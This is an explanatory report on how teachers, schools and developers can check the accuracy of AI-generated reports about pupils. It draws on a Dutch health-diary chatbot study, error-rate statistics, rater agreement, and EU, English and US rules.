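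Each answer the chatbot gives is new, unchecked text that can add errors or make an existing one more convincing. Suppose a report includes the claim that K has not grasped fractions, and K's teacher doubts it and asks the chatbot for the reason. The chatbot might reply that K "struggles to see fractions as parts of a whole", which sounds like a finding but has no more evidence behind it than the original claim.

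The risk is lower when the chatbot retrieves records instead of explaining them. A request such as "Show me K's answers to the fractions questions" has a definite answer, which software can fetch without rewording.

### A short review, applied to Pupil K

A teacher can use what these studies suggest without learning any statistics. The routine below has not itself been tested in a trial. It is meant only for claims that would change what a pupil is taught, which group they join or what the school tells their parents. An example is "Pupil K has not grasped fractions", which could put K in a catch-up group.

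1. **Open the evidence.** Look at the records behind the claim, not at another explanation of it. If there is nothing to open, treat the claim as a guess.
2. **Seek one rival explanation.** Ask what else could have produced the same records.
3. **Compare the claim with classroom observation.** Exercise books, answers in lessons and a short conversation with the pupil all count.
4. **Correct, reject or postpone.** Correct the claim if the records support a different statement. Reject it if better evidence contradicts it or nothing supports it. Postpone the decision if a quick check could settle the matter.

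What happens to the claim about K depends on what the teacher finds:

| K's four answers | What the teacher knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong and two blank | K left for the nurse halfway through. | Correct: "K got 1 of the 2 items attempted right." |
| One right and three careless slips | K solved similar problems correctly all last week. | Reject the claim that K has not grasped fractions. |
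| One right and three with the same mistake, such as ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ | K missed the lesson on common denominators. | Postpone: teach the missing step, then set a few more items. |

The third step works only if the teacher has something to add. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict students' final grades from eight facts about each, such as earlier grades and absences. One group saw an AI prediction before making their own. The other predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. Predicting first made no clear difference to accuracy and left the trainees less confident. But the trainees knew only what the screen showed about the students, whereas K's teacher can draw on weeks of K's work.

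Even that knowledge can be biased, since a teacher who expects little of K may remember only K's mistakes. Checking the exercise book is safer than relying on memory.

For K, the whole routine might take five minutes. Tahir's participants had seven minutes for most of their cases, and at that rate a class of 25 would take nearly three hours. If only five pupils' reports contain a consequential claim, checking them would take 25 minutes at five minutes each, which is realistic once or twice a term.

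The teacher can skip figures that software has already matched to the records, and suggestions that are easy to try and easy to drop. The teacher can also leave polishing the wording for later. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, teachers shortened the drafts they edited from 48 words to 41 on average, mostly with little change in meaning. Shorter feedback may well be better for students, but a teacher can shorten a sentence without checking whether it is true.

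Software might help choose which drafts to review if it is trained to predict which ones contain errors. Borchers and colleagues trained programs to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it. The best one ranked a randomly chosen edited draft above an unedited one about 75% of the time. A system that used these predictions would prioritize the drafts that teachers tend to edit, which are not necessarily the ones with errors.

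Harsh judgements of a pupil are worth checking even when they seem plausible, given how the Greek teachers responded to harsh marks. Teachers can also go through the class list to see whether the report omits anyone they were already worried about, because reviewing its claims will not reveal a missing pupil. A teacher who has no time to review a consequential claim should leave it undecided and not act on it. If the teacher approves it unread, colleagues who later find it in the pupil's file will assume that someone checked it.

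## Testing a reporting system before and during use in schools

A teacher who reviews one report finds out whether that report is right, but not how often the system makes mistakes. To measure that, a developer or school district would need to check many reports against their data. A study of health advice shows how to organise such a test and why it needs more than one group of judges.

### A test with three groups of judges

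Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, tested COACH, a feature that answers users' questions about their entries in Healthy Chronos, a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. Users score their mood, sleep and energy each day and record their activities and personal goals. COACH finds the four most relevant passages on kanker.nl, a Dutch cancer information site, and sends them to GPT-4o with less than three weeks of diary entries. The model then writes claims about the diary, followed by advice that should draw on the passages. A school report that describes a pupil's results and recommends a next step has much the same structure.

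QUORUM is the team's name for its evaluation method, in which three groups judge different things:

| Judges | What they judged | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users | One response each, about their own diary | Fits my situation 3.90 out of 5; will follow the tips 3.90; tone 4.32; length 4.16 |
| 6 cancer information specialists | 50 responses, with two specialists for each | Advice correct 4.02 out of 5; tone 3.73; length 4.00 |
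| 2 developers | 66 claims about diaries and 31 statements of advice, from 10 responses | 79% of claims consistent with the diary; relevant data found for 97% of claims; 22% of advice not traceable to the passages |

The users and specialists were mostly satisfied, but about 14 of the 66 claims did not match the diaries. In most of these, the model overgeneralised from a weak pattern or one with strong counterexamples. In others, it described a pattern that did not exist. The model nearly always found the right columns, so its mistakes were mainly in the conclusions it drew from them.

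The developers counted 22% of the advice as untraceable, including cases where the model only added examples, such as nuts and yoghurt when the site recommended protein-rich food. Without such cases the share fell to 11%, and they found no wrong or harmful advice. With only 31 statements, a 95% interval for the 22% runs from about 11% to 40%.

The responses averaged 6.6 claims about the diary. If one claim in five is wrong and errors are independent, about four in five responses contain at least one error. The users' ratings do not reflect this. But the three groups judged samples of different sizes, and the results do not match one group's judgments to another's, so we cannot tell whether a particular user overlooked a particular error.

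Users could tell when advice did not suit their lives. One was told to seek help from friends and family, but found social activities tiring and did not want to be a burden. Another got tips they had already tried without success. Users could also have checked the claims against their own diaries, but they were not asked to in the survey. Ng and colleagues note that people may be less likely to check text that agrees with what they already believe.

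The specialists could judge whether the advice was sound and whether patients would understand it. In 22 of their 79 remarks, they said that the Dutch was too difficult. Users found it easy to follow, perhaps because they were better educated than most patients. For privacy reasons, the specialists could not see the diaries. "You sleep better after exercise" would have looked equally plausible to them whether or not the diary showed it, so their score of 4.02 for correctness applies only to the advice.

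The developers could check each claim against the diary, but they were not qualified to judge the medical advice and could not know whether it would help. They were also part of the team that built COACH, so outsiders might have been stricter. If a user had entered a bad night as a good one, only that user could have noticed.

A school version could have teachers judge whether a report fits the pupil, assessment specialists judge whether the conclusions follow, and trained raters check each claim against the data. It could improve on the Dutch study by giving all three groups the same reports and letting the specialists see the data with names removed. The 79% should not be taken as an estimate for a current school system, because the study tested GPT-4o, which is now old, on health diary data rather than school marks.

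### Choosing the reports

The test needs two separate samples. A random sample of real reports shows how often errors occur in normal use, and a set of constructed cases shows how the system handles difficult data. Mixing them would distort the error rate, because difficult cases would be far more common in the test than in schools.

The real reports should come from every subject and year group in which schools will use the system. They should also include enough pupils from smaller groups to compare error rates, since some models make more mistakes about some groups than others. Last year's data work well because the school already knows what happened next.

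For the constructed cases, the developer writes down what a sound report would do before running the system:

| Constructed case | What a sound report does |
|---|---|
| Three pupils missed the spring quiz | Compares only pupils with both scores, and gives their number |
| A class of four pupils | Gives the marks without comparing groups |
| Half the class rose by 4 marks and half fell by 4 | States that the average stayed the same and that individual scores did not |
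| An autumn quiz out of 20 and a spring quiz out of 25 | Puts both on the same scale before comparing them |
| One question on a topic | Gives the answer and makes no judgement about the topic |

The developer can also simulate 100 classes in which no pupil's knowledge changes and scores vary only by chance. A 95% interval for the average gain should exclude zero in about five of them. If the reports describe progress in 40, the system is presenting chance variation as improvement.

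### How many claims to check

Suppose 2% of a system's claims are wrong and the errors occur independently. The chance that a report with 30 claims has no errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even though about 45% of such reports contain at least one error.

Errors tend to come in groups. For example, if the program records an absent pupil's score as zero, every claim that uses the class average is wrong. At the extreme, an error rate of 2% could mean that every claim in one report out of 50 is wrong and the other 49 reports have no errors. Developers should therefore publish both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of reports with at least one wrong claim.

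Finding no errors in a small sample of claims is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked approximates this upper limit, so after 30 claims without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 10%.

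These limits are too optimistic when errors come in groups. The usual correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number checked per report and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same report go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Take ρ = 0.1 as an illustration:

| Sample of 300 claims | Equivalent independent claims | Highest error rate still plausible if none are wrong |
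|---|---|---|
| All 30 claims from 10 reports | 77 | About 4% |
| 5 random claims from 60 reports | 214 | About 1.4% |

The second sample takes about the same effort and gives a much better answer. Raters still have to read some reports in full, because checking a sample of claims cannot show what a report leaves out.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate for some pupils. If only 20 of the 300 claims concern pupils with missing marks and none is wrong, an error rate of 14% for such pupils is still plausible, even if the claims are independent. This is another reason to deliberately test the system on missing data.

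### Judging the claims

At least two trained raters should judge each claim separately with the source data in front of them. They can use the earlier categories of supported, contradicted, unsupported and misleading. They should first practise on other reports and agree on what vague words mean. The developers in the Dutch study had a list of definitions and still disagreed over phrases such as "the last few days" and "often".

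The two developers' overall kappa was 0.58, which counts as moderate agreement. When one judged a claim consistent with the diary, the other agreed 85% of the time, but when one judged a claim inconsistent, the other agreed only 48% of the time. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the 79% figure depends partly on those discussions. The specialists also differed in their average ratings for correctness, with one giving 2.75 and another 4.88, which Ng and colleagues attribute to some being stricter than others. With only one specialist, the result could have been mediocre or excellent, depending on who was chosen.

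Simple percentage agreement hides this problem because most claims are correct. Suppose two raters each mark 12 of 300 claims as wrong but have only 6 of those claims in common. They agree on 288 claims, or 96%. With so few errors, chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.48.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both raters missed. If discussion confirms that all 18 marked claims are wrong, the first rater found 6 of the 12 errors that the second rater found, which suggests that each rater catches about half of all errors. The total would then be about 24, including about 6 that neither rater found. This estimate assumes that the raters miss errors independently. If both miss the same subtle kind, the true number is higher. Planting known errors among the claims measures more directly how many the raters catch.

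Errors should also be weighted by the harm they could do, because writing "12.9" instead of 12.8 does much less harm than putting a pupil in a catch-up group based on another pupil's marks. A developer might give 1 penalty point for a harmless slip, 5 for a claim that would mislead a teacher, and 25 for one that could change what happens to a pupil. A system that made 12 harmless slips in 300 claims would then score 12, while one that made just two errors of the most serious kind would score 50. The weights are a matter of judgement, so teachers should help to set them before anyone sees the results. It is also sensible to hold back any system that makes an error of the most serious kind until its developer has found and fixed the cause, whatever its total score.

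### Repeat runs, new models and corrections

A language model can write a different report each time it receives the same data. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single run will probably miss it. Ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Repeating the constructed cases takes little work, because a program can check most of the figures and people need to read only the rest.

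The results apply to the version that the developer tested. A supplier may later switch to another model, edit the prompt or change how the program handles absences, and a school may never find out. In *Study*, a September 2026 EdSurge article, Apfel quotes Matt Moyer, the principal of an elementary school in Pennsylvania, who discovered that some tools his school already used contained AI that nobody had mentioned. Lora Kaiser, who heads an organisation that studies the market for teaching materials, wants schools to be able to choose whether to accept a new AI feature.

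Repeating the 300-claim check after a change will catch only a large drop in quality. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors would rise from 6 to 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer would need to check about 1,100 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The constructed cases are more useful here, because the developer can run the old and new versions on identical data and read every report that has changed, starting with those about individual pupils.

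Once schools are using the system, a log of corrections can reveal faults that no one thought to test for. Each entry should include the original claim, the teacher's correction, the reason for it, and the versions of the model and prompt. If ten teachers make the same correction, they have probably found a single fault in the calculation or the prompt.

The log of teachers' corrections doesn't give the true error rate, because teachers leave some errors uncorrected. Suppose teachers correct 10 of 2,000 claims (0.5%), but raters who check a random 300 of those claims find 6 errors (2%). Teachers are then catching roughly a quarter of the errors. If corrections fall after an update, the reports may have improved or teachers may have stopped checking them. Raters can tell which only by checking a new random sample.

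### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, the text on *AI Act Documents* includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer what someone learns next. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy.

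Schools cannot rely on these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the same date.

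The education category does not mention reports to teachers, so whether it covers them depends on what the system does. A system that uses K's answers to work out what K understands and recommend lessons appears to fit the description, but software that only puts a teacher's own marks into sentences may not. In its examples on admissions, the European Commission explains that a system may fall outside the high-risk category if it does only preparatory work and does not profile people. A report that labels every pupil as a type of reader probably profiles them.

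Schools in England can already use the product standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated in January. The standards cover reports to teachers, since their list of uses includes performance analytics and report generation. Suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions or models before release. Products should perform consistently and should not express "unjustified confidence". The statement "Pupil K has not grasped fractions" is a good example of such confidence. Suppliers also need evidence for their claims and a formal complaints procedure.

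The standards do not set a maximum error rate or require anyone to check the claims in reports against the data. Their section on recording prompts and responses applies to products for learners, so a school that wants these records for teachers' reports has to ask for them.

In November 2026 the department set out plans for a scheme to certify management information systems, the software in which schools keep their records. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the government would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers joined. Certification would depend on safety requirements, and Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) quotes the aim of reducing "emotional or developmental harm to children". A product could therefore be certified and still write inaccurate reports. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten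 education platforms, has urged MPs to base assurance on independent tests of how systems behave rather than on suppliers' documents.

The US Department of Education wrote to grant recipients in July 2025 about spending federal money on AI, but set no accuracy test for reports to teachers. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026), by the American education research centre CRPE, draws partly on a survey of 29 state education agencies and finds that most states' action on AI in schools is still ad hoc and fragmented. CRPE expects most decisions about implementation to remain local. *What's Out There?* (2026), by AIR, a research organisation that is developing a way to test classroom AI tools, notes that educators need guidance on judging whether AI output is accurate. For now, an American district that wants a tested reporting system will usually have to require testing in its own contract.

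### What suppliers can show

Public evidence from suppliers is scarce. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews American teaching materials, examined what ten companies published about their AI products. Only one cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Two named an independent evaluator of their AI feature, but one evaluation was a certificate for bias and transparency and the other was a rating of learning quality. Several cited research on an older product to which they had since added AI.

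The ten companies were a selected cross-section, so "one in ten" is not an estimate for the whole market. EdReports looked only at public material and tested no products, and some companies may have unpublished evidence. The finding still matters to buyers, who usually see the same public material.

A tool might raise scores by prompting teachers to look at pupils' work more often, even if some of its explanations are wrong. Better outcomes would therefore not show that its reports are accurate. Accurate reports might also have no effect on learning because teachers are too busy to act on them. Researchers can measure the effect on learning with a randomised trial and test accuracy by checking the reports' claims against the data. A school that plans to act on statements about individual pupils needs the accuracy check even if the supplier already has evidence of better outcomes.

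Every company in the EdReports review presented its AI as supporting teachers rather than replacing them, and nearly all described their products as trusted, loved or used by educators. They rarely explained publicly how they had measured that trust. Many also did not disclose which model they used, which makes it hard for a school to know when the model has changed.

A school or district can ask for more specific things before it signs a contract:

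1. **An error rate with its details.** The supplier should state how many claims and reports people checked, who they were, how well they agreed, and which version they tested.
2. **Results for difficult data.** These should cover cases the school really has, such as small classes and pupils who join in the middle of the year.
3. **Notice of changes.** The contract should name the model and let the school keep a new version switched off until it has seen fresh test results.
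4. **Access to records.** The school should be able to see the source data, prompt and version behind any report, along with its teachers' corrections.
5. **A trial on last year's data.** Teachers can compare the reports with what they now know about those pupils.

A single school can run the trial, though only on a small scale. If two teachers check 60 claims from 60 different reports and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. But if one claim in five were wrong, as in the Dutch study, they could expect to find about 12 errors, which is more than enough reason not to buy the system.
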